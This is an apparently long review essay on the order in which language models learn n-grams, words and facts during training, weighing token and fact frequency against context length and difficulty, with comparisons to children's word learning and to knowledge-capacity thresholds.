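The unigram weight stays positive to the end of training, and it is larger in smaller models. For a given 5-gram probability, the models still give common words more probability than rare ones. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias toward frequent words, but at least part of it may be a reasonable correction for sparse data. Suppose a four-word context occurs twice in the corpus and "giraffe" follows it once. The 5-gram estimate for "giraffe" is 50%, but a good predictor would give it a much lower probability,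 because two occurrences are little evidence and "giraffe" is a rare word. In a regression, this correction would appear as a positive unigram weight.

### Matching n-grams without storing them

A model can match n-gram probabilities without containing a table of n-grams. These probabilities estimate what comes next in real text, so any model that learns to predict real text will tend to agree with them, however it makes its predictions. The smallest Pythia model's predictions go through a bigram stage even though the model is too small to store a full bigram table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table would have 2.5 billion entries, about 180 times the model's number of parameters. Most of the entries would be zero or nearly zero, but the model must still compress the rest.

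*Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) used adjective order to test whether language models store phrases or generalize from them. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", though both are grammatical. The study collected 9,396 such phrases and checked whether Pythia models gave the original order a higher probability than the reversed one. With the rest of the sentence as context, the smallest model did so for 85.0% of phrases and the largest for 91.7%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model formed most of its preferences within the first 2,000 steps, or 1.4% of its training.

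The frequency of the two adjective orders in the Pile explains much of this. Choosing the more common order gives the right answer for 86.8% of the phrases. A model could reach that score by storing counts of adjective pairs.

To find out whether the models did this, Jumelet and colleagues went through the first 10% of Pythia's training data batch by batch and counted how often each pair had occurred by each checkpoint. They could then test a model on pairs that had not yet appeared in its training data in either order. At best, the models still ordered about 85% of these correctly. Other bigram counts, such as how often the second adjective comes directly before the noun, help somewhat with unseen pairs. But no such count predicted the order in much more than 60% of the full set of phrases, so the models had probably learned something more general from other pairs.

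The count for "large wooden" understates the evidence for putting size before material because "small metal" and "big plastic" also support that order, an example of the redundancy described earlier. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training, probably because the pairs still unseen by then were unusual.

Models may still store some n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence of neurons that respond only to a few specific n-grams, and of circuits in Pythia that predict the next token from the current one alone. Those circuits persist through training but become less effective. Other mechanisms develop later, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it in the prompt.

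### Longer contexts are also rarer

Suppose a corpus contains "the" 60,000 times and "one of the" 300 times. A model then gets 200 times as many examples of what follows "the" as of what follows "one of the". It gets even more examples of unigram frequencies, because they don't depend on context and every token in the corpus is an example.

If learning time is proportional to 1/frequency, the model needs 200 times as long to learn what follows "one of the". The frequency hypothesis thus predicts the observed order without assuming that long contexts are harder to learn. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that simplicity biases in general may be preferences for patterns that occur disproportionately often and happen to be simple.

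The rival explanation is that short-range rules are simpler to compute. A network predicting from the current token alone only has to connect that token to its likely successors, while one predicting from two tokens has to bring information forward from the earlier token and combine it with the current one. Rende and colleagues show how this could delay the learning of higher-order relations in a simplified two-layer network. The second layer can learn pairwise relations on its own, but higher-order relations need both layers. If all the weights start at zero, the first layer receives no gradient until the second has started learning, however common the higher-order patterns are.

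*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes another possible cause. Networks that predict from a shorter context than the task requires are at near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes and training slows.

Both explanations appear in Belrose and colleagues' theoretical argument for the simplicity bias. They expand the loss into a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data. Frequency enters because the statistic for a pair of tokens reflects how often the pair occurs, which is no more often than either token alone. But there are many more possible pairs than tokens, which they expect to roughly cancel this difference. That leaves a factor of 1/n! on the terms of order n (1/2 for pairs, 1/6 for triples, 1/24 for groups of four), which comes from the expansion and does not depend on the corpus. They offer this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

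Whether frequency or difficulty explains the learning order also depends on what counts as one skill. Knowing what follows "one of the" is rarely needed, but the general ability to combine the last three tokens is useful almost everywhere. If models learn long contexts late because they lack this general ability, the reason must be difficulty rather than frequency. If they have the ability but need examples of each phrase, frequency may explain the delay.

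### Separating length from frequency

The two explanations imply different learning orders for rare bigrams and common trigrams. For example, "zinc oxide" might occur three times per million tokens and "as well as" 300 times. A model should learn to predict the last word of "as well as" first if frequency sets the order, but the last word of "zinc oxide" first if context length does. A fair test would need many such pairs, and it could not use raw surprisal, because "as" is a common word that a model predicts fairly well before it has learned any phrase. The trigram should count as learned only once the model predicts "as" better after "as well" than after "well" alone.

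None of the checkpoint studies described above makes this comparison, but Wang and colleagues have the data for something close to it. For each token in their validation text, they found the shortest context that gives 90% of the benefit of the full context. The delay described earlier for tokens that need long contexts kept growing even beyond 256 tokens, but they plotted it separately from the delay for rare tokens. Sorting the tokens by both context length and frequency would show whether context length still matters among equally common tokens. This would only approximate the comparison, because a token's overall frequency is not the frequency of the phrase it completes.

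A stronger test would change the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost. Training on small artificial languages is cheaper, and two studies have used them to vary context directly.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) taught small models artificial facts and randomly assigned each one to shallow or deep evidence. A short context was enough to tell the right answer from a paired wrong one when the evidence was shallow, but deep evidence required a longer context because no shorter statistic favored either answer. The facts, initial weights and stream of batches were otherwise matched. Among the facts that the models learned earliest, deep evidence made learning take about 4.3 times as long.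 In a second experiment with three transformer designs and two other artificial languages, it took between 1.75 and 2.86 times as long.

This is good evidence that the depth of the evidence affects learning time. But it separates difficulty from frequency only if the deciding contexts were equally common in both conditions. If the deep construction spread the same evidence over more distinct contexts, each context would be rarer, and frequency would account for some of the delay.

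Picozzi also used n-gram statistics to predict when Pythia models learn real facts. The predictor is based on how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the corpus favor the right answer over an alternative. Its typical error was a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps. Guessing the same learning time for every fact was far worse at 160 million parameters, with an error factor of about 4.6, but almost as accurate as the predictor at 410 million.

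The other study found a case in which the usual order of learning disappears. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token sequences. A random grammar generated each sequence as a small tree, in which a starting symbol produced two hidden symbols, each of which produced two tokens. The third token gives the most direct clue to the fourth, since both come from the same hidden symbol. The first two tokens also give clues, but only through the starting symbol.

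In dense grammars, where each symbol can expand in many ways, the transformers learned to use the third token first. With a vocabulary of 48 tokens, they then made no progress until training time had increased roughly a thousandfold, when they learned to use the other two. Doubling the vocabulary doubled the time needed for the first stage and multiplied the time for the second by about eight. In sparse grammars, where each symbol can expand in only a few ways, the transformers learned to use all three tokens at essentially the same time. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the learning time by only about 1.4.

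The plateau appeared in only one of the two kinds of grammar, which suggests that long contexts aren't always much harder to use. Frequency may explain the difference. In a dense grammar, almost any three tokens can occur together, so a particular three-token context is far rarer than its last token, and the gap widens as the vocabulary grows. In a sparse grammar, few combinations occur, so the gap is much smaller and doesn't grow with the vocabulary. But sparse grammars also make the next token easier to predict from its context, so the experiment changes the strength of the patterns as well as their frequency.

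For the sparse case, the researchers derived that a simple model trained with Adam takes about √V steps to learn a context that makes up 1/V of the data. If the same rule held in natural text, "one of the" would take only about 14 times as long to learn as "the", despite being 200 times less frequent.

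## Checkpoint studies of single words and tokens

N-gram studies compare a model's overall predictions with corpus statistics. Testing the frequency hypothesis directly requires an acquisition time for each thing a model learns, and words are the easiest to list. When researchers average a word's surprisal over many sentences, the word's frequency predicts its acquisition time almost perfectly. Frequency is a weaker predictor for single tokens in particular sentences, and some of the agreement between frequency and acquisition time comes from how researchers define acquisition.

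### 611 words in four models

Chang and Bergen took their words from a checklist that child-language researchers give parents to mark the words their child says. Of its 651 words, 611 were single tokens for the models. The four models were two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. GPT-2 and one LSTM predicted each token from the text before it, while BERT and the other LSTM used the text on both sides. The models had between 37 and 109 million parameters and trained for a million steps on books and Wikipedia articles.

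At about 200 points in training, the researchers measured each word's average surprisal over up to 512 unseen examples. They fitted a sigmoid to each word's averages and used the halfway rule described earlier to find its acquisition time. They then used a regression to predict the logarithm of that time from five properties of the word: the logarithm of its frequency, the average length of the sequences it appears in, its number of letters, its concreteness as rated by people, and its word class. They ran the same regression on the ages at which half of children say each word.

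| | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| R², frequency alone | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.01 |
| R², all five properties | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Words in longer sentences | Later (no effect in one LSTM) | Later |
| Longer words | Earlier | Later |
| Concrete words | No effect | Earlier |
| Word class | Nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives (only in the models that use preceding text) | Nouns first, function words last |

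The first words that all four models learned included "the", "of" and "she", all among the most frequent 3% of words. The last included "zebra", "popsicle" and "quack", all from the least frequent 15%. The effect of word length is surprising because the models have no information about how many letters a token has. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make them harder to learn at a given frequency.

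### How much depends on the measure

The halfway rule favors common words because a model can reach the cutoff by learning only how common they are. In one LSTM, the cutoff for "for" was about 9.7 bits, halfway between 14.9 for random guessing and a best score of 4.4, and the word's frequency alone is enough to reach it. The surprisal of "lollipop", by contrast, rose above the level of random guessing early in training. All four models went through this stage, in which their predictions moved toward the unigram frequencies and then away from them.

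A stricter cutoff removes the shortcut. For the earlier example of a word that makes up one token in 500, a cutoff 90% of the way down would be about 5.2 bits, below the 9 bits that a model reaches from frequency alone. Chang and Bergen repeated their regressions with cutoffs at every 10%, and models still learned more frequent words earlier. The shortcut therefore can't fully explain the effect of frequency, but the direction of the effect doesn't show how much variance frequency explains at the stricter cutoffs.

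Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models and counted a word as learned when its learning curve had mostly flattened, whatever level it had reached. With the usual measure, surprisal in places where the word occurs, frequency alone predicted when 262 words were learned with an R² of 0.61. They also measured how much probability the models gave a word in places where it does not occur, since knowing a word includes knowing where it doesn't belong. For that measure the R² was only 0.06. This may be partly because the models settled on all the words in the sample they inspected at about the same late stage, which left little variation to predict.

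In their regressions for the usual measure, the four properties other than frequency reach an R² of 0.39 without it, and all five together reach 0.62. Frequency adds about 0.22 to what the other four explain, while they add almost nothing once frequency is included. The remaining 0.39 of explained variance could be due to either frequency or the other properties, because common words also tend to be short and abstract.

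*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) measures learning through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token where it enters the network, rather than through surprisal. It compares the distances between words at checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with the distances at the end of training. Frequent words reached their final arrangement sooner than rare words, which still had traces of their random starting values when training ended. The rare words that moved most in the last 85% of training were often technical terms moving closer to their inflected forms.

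Frequency can produce this result directly, because a token's input embedding normally receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the current batch. But the words that settled fastest included function words such as "the" and "of", which are also the most common words in English, so their grammatical role may contribute too. A settled embedding doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network can use the word well.

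### Children learn words in a different order

Frequency predicts children's word learning much better within a word class than across all words, where its R² is only 0.01. Children hear function words constantly but say them late, which nearly cancels the effect of frequency within classes. "If" is more frequent than 90% of the words in recorded speech to children, yet it is among the last words on the checklist that they say. *Consistency and Variability in Children’s Word Learning Across Languages* reports that frequency and concreteness are the strongest predictors for nouns and for predicates (verbs and adjectives). For function words, the length of the word and of the sentences around it matter more. The regressions by Ficarra and colleagues show the same pattern for children. Frequency explains almost nothing by itself, but adding it to the other properties raises R² from 0.36 to 0.42.

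Frequency also helps children learn some words more than others. *It's All in the Interaction* (Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the vocabularies of 1,461 children between 16 and 30 months old. Children were more likely to know words that were both frequent and easy to picture than the separate effects of the two properties would predict, and this interaction was stronger in younger children. Hearing a word often is of little use to a child who can't work out what it refers to. A language model doesn't face this obstacle because it only has to predict where the word occurs.

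Children also learn more from each example as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of age. The power was between 10.6 and 13.3 in five groups of children, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds more than a thousandfold. In GPT-2 models trained on speech to children, the corresponding power was about 1, so evidence for a word builds up roughly in proportion to the amount of training. The simplest frequency theories, in which an example counts as much late in learning as early, therefore fit the models better than they fit children.

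The order in which language models learn words has little in common with the order in which children learn them. Ficarra and colleagues tried nine measures, and none gave a correlation above 0.31 between models' acquisition times and children's. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) predicted the ages at which children learn words from frequency, concreteness and word class. Adding the order in which language models learned the words did not improve the prediction. In a separate test, models trained on data from one child's surroundings could distinguish the words that child said from those the child didn't say slightly better than chance, but a simple frequency count did a little better. Comparing when models and children learn words has nevertheless become a standard test. The evaluation for BabyLM, a competition for models trained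 on small corpora, includes the correlation between their acquisition times, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

### One million tokens in context

Averaging over hundreds of sentences hides any differences between them. Chang and colleagues instead followed individual tokens in context. They sampled ten tokens from each of 100,000 unseen sequences and tracked the surprisal of all 1 million tokens through their five training runs. A single token's curve is bumpier than a word's average curve, so they replaced the sigmoid with a flexible line of 25 segments but kept the halfway rule.

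Acquisition times in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.84. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Many tokens had sudden drops in surprisal at the same stage of every run, even though the text was shuffled differently each time. Since the mix of examples is the same throughout training, the researchers conclude that some learning depends on what a model has already learned. Such prerequisites would explain the shared timing, but so would patterns that simply need a large number of examples, as in the quantization model, because every run would reach that number at about the same time.

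The researchers then ran a joint regression on six properties: the token's log frequency, its 5-gram probability (after removing the part that frequency already predicts), the length of the context, how common the words in the context are, how varied the token's usual surroundings are, and its part of speech. They measured forgetting as the total rise in surprisal along a token's fitted curve.

| Share of variance explained | Frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | Added by the other four | Total |
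|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition time | 76.3% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 78.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 1.9% | 61.2% |
| Forgetting | 8.3% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 27.2% |

This is the strongest evidence for frequency from natural text, because it covers a very large sample and includes several rival explanations. Random variation between runs can explain little of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The regression predicts the average of five runs, which should be about 96% reproducible if single runs correlate at 0.84. About 18% of the variance in acquisition times is therefore consistent from run to run but not explained by the six properties.

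However, the near-zero contribution of 5-gram probability is suspicious. How well the previous four tokens predict the next one strongly affects the final surprisal, so it should also affect when a model learns the prediction. The contribution is probably near zero because the halfway rule often records when a model learns how common a token is, before it has learned to use the context. Raw 5-gram probability also correlates with log frequency at 0.63, and the researchers' method attributes all of that overlap to frequency.

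Some of the early acquisition times reflect little or no learning. Among the tokens with the lowest 5-gram probabilities, 122 were also among the first 1% to be "acquired". For 96% of these, the model's surprisal never fell more than 5% below chance level. A token counted as acquired once its surprisal was halfway between chance and its best level, so when the best level was barely better than chance, a tiny early improvement was enough.

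Frequency predicts forgetting much less well than it predicts acquisition. Models are less likely to forget common tokens, but 5-gram probability matters more. Chang and colleagues point out that a rise in surprisal doesn't always mean the model has become worse. A model that replaces a crude guess with a better general rule will lose accuracy on the tokens for which the guess happened to be right.

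### Learning times in a larger model

Wang and colleagues applied this approach at closer to industrial scale, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics, reasoning and code. They recorded the model's loss on a fixed set of validation tokens and took each token's learning time from the midpoint of the S-curve given earlier. Most tokens were learned early, with a long tail learned later.

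They then plotted the average learning time in three ways. Two of the plots show the delays mentioned earlier, for rare tokens and for tokens that need long contexts. The third groups tokens by domain. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned first, followed by mathematics and factual material, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code. Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones, which the researchers think may be due to how the tokenizer splits Chinese text or to the balance of the corpus.

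The domains differed much more in when models learned their tokens than in how they learned them. In every domain, the typical drop in loss was within 5% of the overall figure in size and within about 16% in steepness. When the researchers aligned the drops by their midpoints, the average shapes were almost identical across domains. This is consistent with models learning code through the same sort of events as ordinary prose, but with more of those events late in training.

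### What the averages leave out

A plot of averages can make frequency look like a better predictor than it is. Suppose ten equally large groups of tokens are sorted from rarest to most frequent, and the average logarithm (base 10) of the learning time falls by 0.1 from each group to the next. The averages then form a straight line, however much learning times vary within each group. If they typically vary by a factor of 1.3 (a standard deviation of 0.1), frequency explains 89% of the variance. If they vary by a factor of 3 (a standard deviation of 0.5), frequency explains only 25%, and a token from one group has a 56% chance of being learned before a token from the next rarer group.

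Wang and colleagues report the averages but not the spread around them. For the two earlier studies, the spread among items of equal frequency can be calculated from the variance that frequency leaves unexplained in the regressions. Chang and Bergen's words have a typical R² of 0.92, so the spread among words of equal frequency is 28% as wide as the overall spread of acquisition times. For the 1 million tokens, it is 49% as wide.

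These figures also depend on how widely the frequencies range. If the log frequencies were only a third as spread out, and the slope and scatter stayed the same, the R² would fall from 0.92 to about 0.56 for the words and from 0.76 to about 0.26 for the tokens in context.

Separate plots also can't show how much each cause contributes when the causes occur together. Suppose a model learns every token that needs only a short context at step 10,000 and every token that needs a long one at step 50,000, regardless of frequency. If 80% of common tokens need only a short context but 80% of rare tokens need a long one, the average learning time is 18,000 steps for common tokens and 42,000 for rare ones. A plot by frequency would slope steeply even though frequency had no effect.

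Code's place in the learning order is hard to interpret for the same reason. Code contains many rare names, and predicting it often requires information from far back in the file. If code makes up only a small part of the corpus, the model also sees fewer examples of its patterns. Any of these could cause models to learn code last, as could the difficulty of the reasoning behind it.

Wang and colleagues report no joint regression on frequency, context length and domain. The two studies by Chang and co-workers and the one by Ficarra and colleagues report joint regressions, but without domain as a predictor. Their only measure of context length is the number of tokens available before the target, which can be much larger than the number a model needs. Researchers could fill part of this gap without training a new model by using the loss curves that Wang and colleagues have published for 1 million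 tokens.

### One word, many learning times

A word has only one unigram frequency, but a model learns to predict it at different points in training depending on the context. The token "4" might complete "the 4th of July", "2 + 2 = 4" or the answer to a long word problem. The first requires only knowing a common phrase, the second a memorized sum or simple arithmetic, and the third several steps of reasoning. One of the forgotten tokens in the study of five runs is the "lane" in "fastlane", a software name that appears earlier in the same passage. Predicting it there means copying the earlier name, which is a different task from predicting "lane" after "a narrow country".

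Wang and colleagues suggest a simple rule for such cases. If predicting a token requires several regularities, the model can predict it well only after learning the last of them, so

τ(x) ≈ max τ(r), taken over all the regularities r that token x needs.

If a model learns number words at step 1,000, the format of word problems at step 20,000 and multistep arithmetic at step 200,000, it learns to predict the "4" in the answer at about step 200,000. That timing could depend on how often the text requires multistep arithmetic, whatever the answer, but it doesn't depend on how often "4" occurs. The researchers assume that a model learns a prediction only once it has learned every regularity the prediction requires, and they use this rule to explain the long tail of learning times. Real predictions can also improve gradually as the model learns each regularity.

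Frequency explains over 90% of the variance for whole words but only 76% for tokens in context. One reason may be that the whole-word results are averaged over 512 sentences, which removes differences between easy and hard uses of a word that a single frequency can't predict. The two studies used different corpora and different samples of words, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

Results for single words are also limited evidence about the frequency hypothesis. Skills such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject or adding two numbers each affect the prediction of thousands of different words, and predicting each word depends on many skills. A model could learn words in order of frequency and still learn these skills in an order that has little to do with how often they are needed in the training text.

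## Factual knowledge: mentions, repetition and model size

Facts avoid some of the problems that words pose. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence is useful mainly in texts about Dante's origins, so counting those texts roughly measures how often the fact is useful. Such facts also seem about equally hard to learn, since each links a subject to an answer. If they are, models should learn them in order of how often they appear in the corpus. On average they do, but the effect of each mention depends on its wording, its timing and the rest of the corpus.

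### Facts are only roughly alike

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the size of facts in bits. They invented people and chose each person's attributes at random. A university major, chosen from 100 options, carries 6.6 bits of information, while a birth date, chosen from 67,200, carries 16. Storing the date therefore takes more than twice as much capacity.

The kind of answer matters too. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked facts about places and facts about names separately through the training of OLMo-7B. For names, the right answer was among the model's ten most likely candidates fairly early, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. The acquisition time of such a fact therefore depends heavily on whether knowing it means ranking the answer in the top ten or ranking it first.

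Mentions are also hard to count. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled the mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia. Over 97% of the passages retrieved for an entity using these labels were about that entity. For text searches, that share fell as low as 27% as more passages were retrieved.

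### Rare facts in finished models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first large counts. They used software to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 of the matches by hand. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

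The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 training documents contained both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. Counts of the subject alone or the answer alone predicted accuracy less well, and they did not correlate with it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

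Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores measure how easy an answer is to find, which may have little to do with how hard it is to memorize.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence. Researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The questions were the same in both runs, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy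 a model would lose if only half of the relevant documents were removed.

Counting entities in a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used an entity's popularity as a stand-in for how often it is discussed on the web. Later studies of rare facts often use the paper's question set, PopQA, which was generated from the public database Wikidata. However, popularity describes an entity rather than a particular fact about it, so Dante's fame does not determine how many documents mention his birthplace.

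BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that matching human accuracy on these questions would take more than 10^18 parameters, though their introduction puts the size needed for competitive accuracy at 10^15. Recent models have stored far more rare facts than one would expect from either figure.

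*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from recalling it. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text that precedes it on the Wikipedia page. It counts as recalled if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first.

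| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are now mostly a problem of recall. But the gap in encoding is small partly because of a ceiling effect. The model had failed to encode 5.5% of the facts from rarely viewed pages and 0.5% of those from popular ones, so failure was eleven times as common for the rarer facts. Smaller models had much larger encoding gaps. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of all facts that a model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

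In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) put frequency and size into one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on a topic explained 60% of the variance in reference quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size among the Llama models, and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in publications across all 16 models. The effect of publications is hard to interpret because a larger field has more papers to remember as well as more text about its famous ones.

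### The order over training steps

All of these studies tested finished models, so they provide evidence about the order in which facts appear as models get larger. Finding out when a model learns a fact during training requires testing checkpoints.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. They estimated each fact's frequency from the number of documents that contain both its subject and its object. At steps 5,000 and 10,000, frequency and recall were only weakly related. The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved afterwards.

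These correlations describe the average recall at each frequency. To predict whether the model would recall an individual fact, the researchers chose the frequency cutoff in each language that best separated the facts it recalled from those it didn't. The cutoffs classified between 60% (Spanish) and 84% (Greek) of facts correctly. The English cutoff classified 82% correctly, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been almost as accurate.

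Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on their labeled Wikipedia text, so the researchers knew which entities appeared at each step. The models answered 66% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions. They learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. The difference in forgetting may be partly because a model can't forget a fact it never learned. The trends differed between types of relation, and the models learned facts better from text that named the entities explicitly.

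### How many exposures a fact needs

Researchers who invent the facts can control every mention of them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments, each mention of an invented person was a biography with newly chosen sentences in a new order. Models trained only on these biographies could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about half that after 100. Each person accounts for a little over 50 bits, including the name, so a model with 100 million parameters could learn about 4 million people at 1,000 exposures and about 2 million at 100.

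When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with other text, adding seven tokens of useless data for every useful one, the models' capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was a factor of 1.3 below what 100 exposures had achieved without the useless data. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the drop at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, without making the facts more frequent.

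In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text and found sharp thresholds. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With the share fixed, the number of biographies learned jumped similarly as model size increased.

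Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the small model's accuracy was still near zero at the end of an extended run, after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The model was large enough to hold the biographies. At 50 bits each, they would take up 16 million bits, little more than a tenth of its capacity by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. A fixed number of required examples, like the threshold τ in the quantization model, cannot explain why 100 exposures are enough in one corpus and 3,000 are too few in another.

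Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds as competition for space. Suppose that the best possible loss on web text falls with the model's capacity M as A·M^−α, plus a constant. One more bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA·M^−(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. A bit spent on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. An ideal model should therefore store the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold

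f_thres ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

A birth date takes 16 bits to store but also saves 16 bits of surprisal each time it comes up, so the saving per bit stored depends only on how often the fact occurs. As ideal models get larger, they should therefore learn facts in order of frequency, even if the facts differ in size.

To test the formula, the researchers varied how often 10,000 biographies appeared in the training data and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size still reached 80% accuracy. This threshold fell with model size M as M^−1.15, close to the predicted M^−1.28, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The popularity threshold on PopQA also fell roughly as a power of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates.

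In the same experiments, the number of steps the small model needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the biography share for shares from 80% down to about 40%, as the simplest frequency theories predict. Below that, the number of steps grew much faster. At 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares. Frequency still determined the order of learning, even though facts near the threshold took disproportionately long.

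Discarding some facts can bring the rest over the threshold. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of them and repeated those more often, so that biographies made up the same share of the corpus, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

### The plateau before recall

How soon a model learns a fact can also depend on how common other facts are. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies and found that it learned in three phases. It first learned the overall distribution of answers, such as which universities are common. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level an ideal model would reach with no information about any individual. It began to connect people with their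 attributes only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the answer. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The ability to look up a fact is therefore a prerequisite that all the facts share.

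When everyone appeared equally often, the plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, so it lasted longer when each person appeared less often. Making some people much more common shortened the plateau, because the model could develop the lookup mechanism on them. But the rare people then appeared even less often, so the model learned their attributes more slowly after the plateau. The best compromise was to train on a small group first and then on everyone equally. How long a model takes to learn a rare fact thus depends on that fact's frequency and on whether the model has already developed the lookup mechanism on more common facts.

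### A hundred copies and a hundred mentions

A count of the documents that mention two things together doesn't distinguish copies from independent documents. Suppose that an architect called Ada Finch designed the library in a town called Marlow. The count for Finch and the library is 100 if a corpus contains 100 copies of a single web page with the sentence "Marlow Library, designed by Ada Finch, opened in 1931." It is also 100 if the corpus instead contains 100 independent documents that mention both, including a news report, an obituary of Finch, a walking guide and a letter complaining about the roof.

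In the first corpus, a model can predict "Ada Finch" by memorizing one sentence. That corpus doesn't train it to predict the name after any other wording, or to name the library when the text starts with Finch. In the second corpus, memorizing one sentence helps with only one document. The documents share the connection between the building and the person, so learning that connection helps with many of them. Independent documents are also better evidence that the fact is true, because a mistake on the copied page would appear 100 times. If the developers remove duplicates before training, the first corpus shrinks to a single mention.

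Allen-Zhu and Li compared repeating a fact in the same words with repeating it in different words. Models trained 1,000 times on one fixed biography of each person stored nearly as many bits as models trained on 1,000 differently worded biographies of each person. However, the paper cites earlier work in which models trained on fixed biographies could repeat the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

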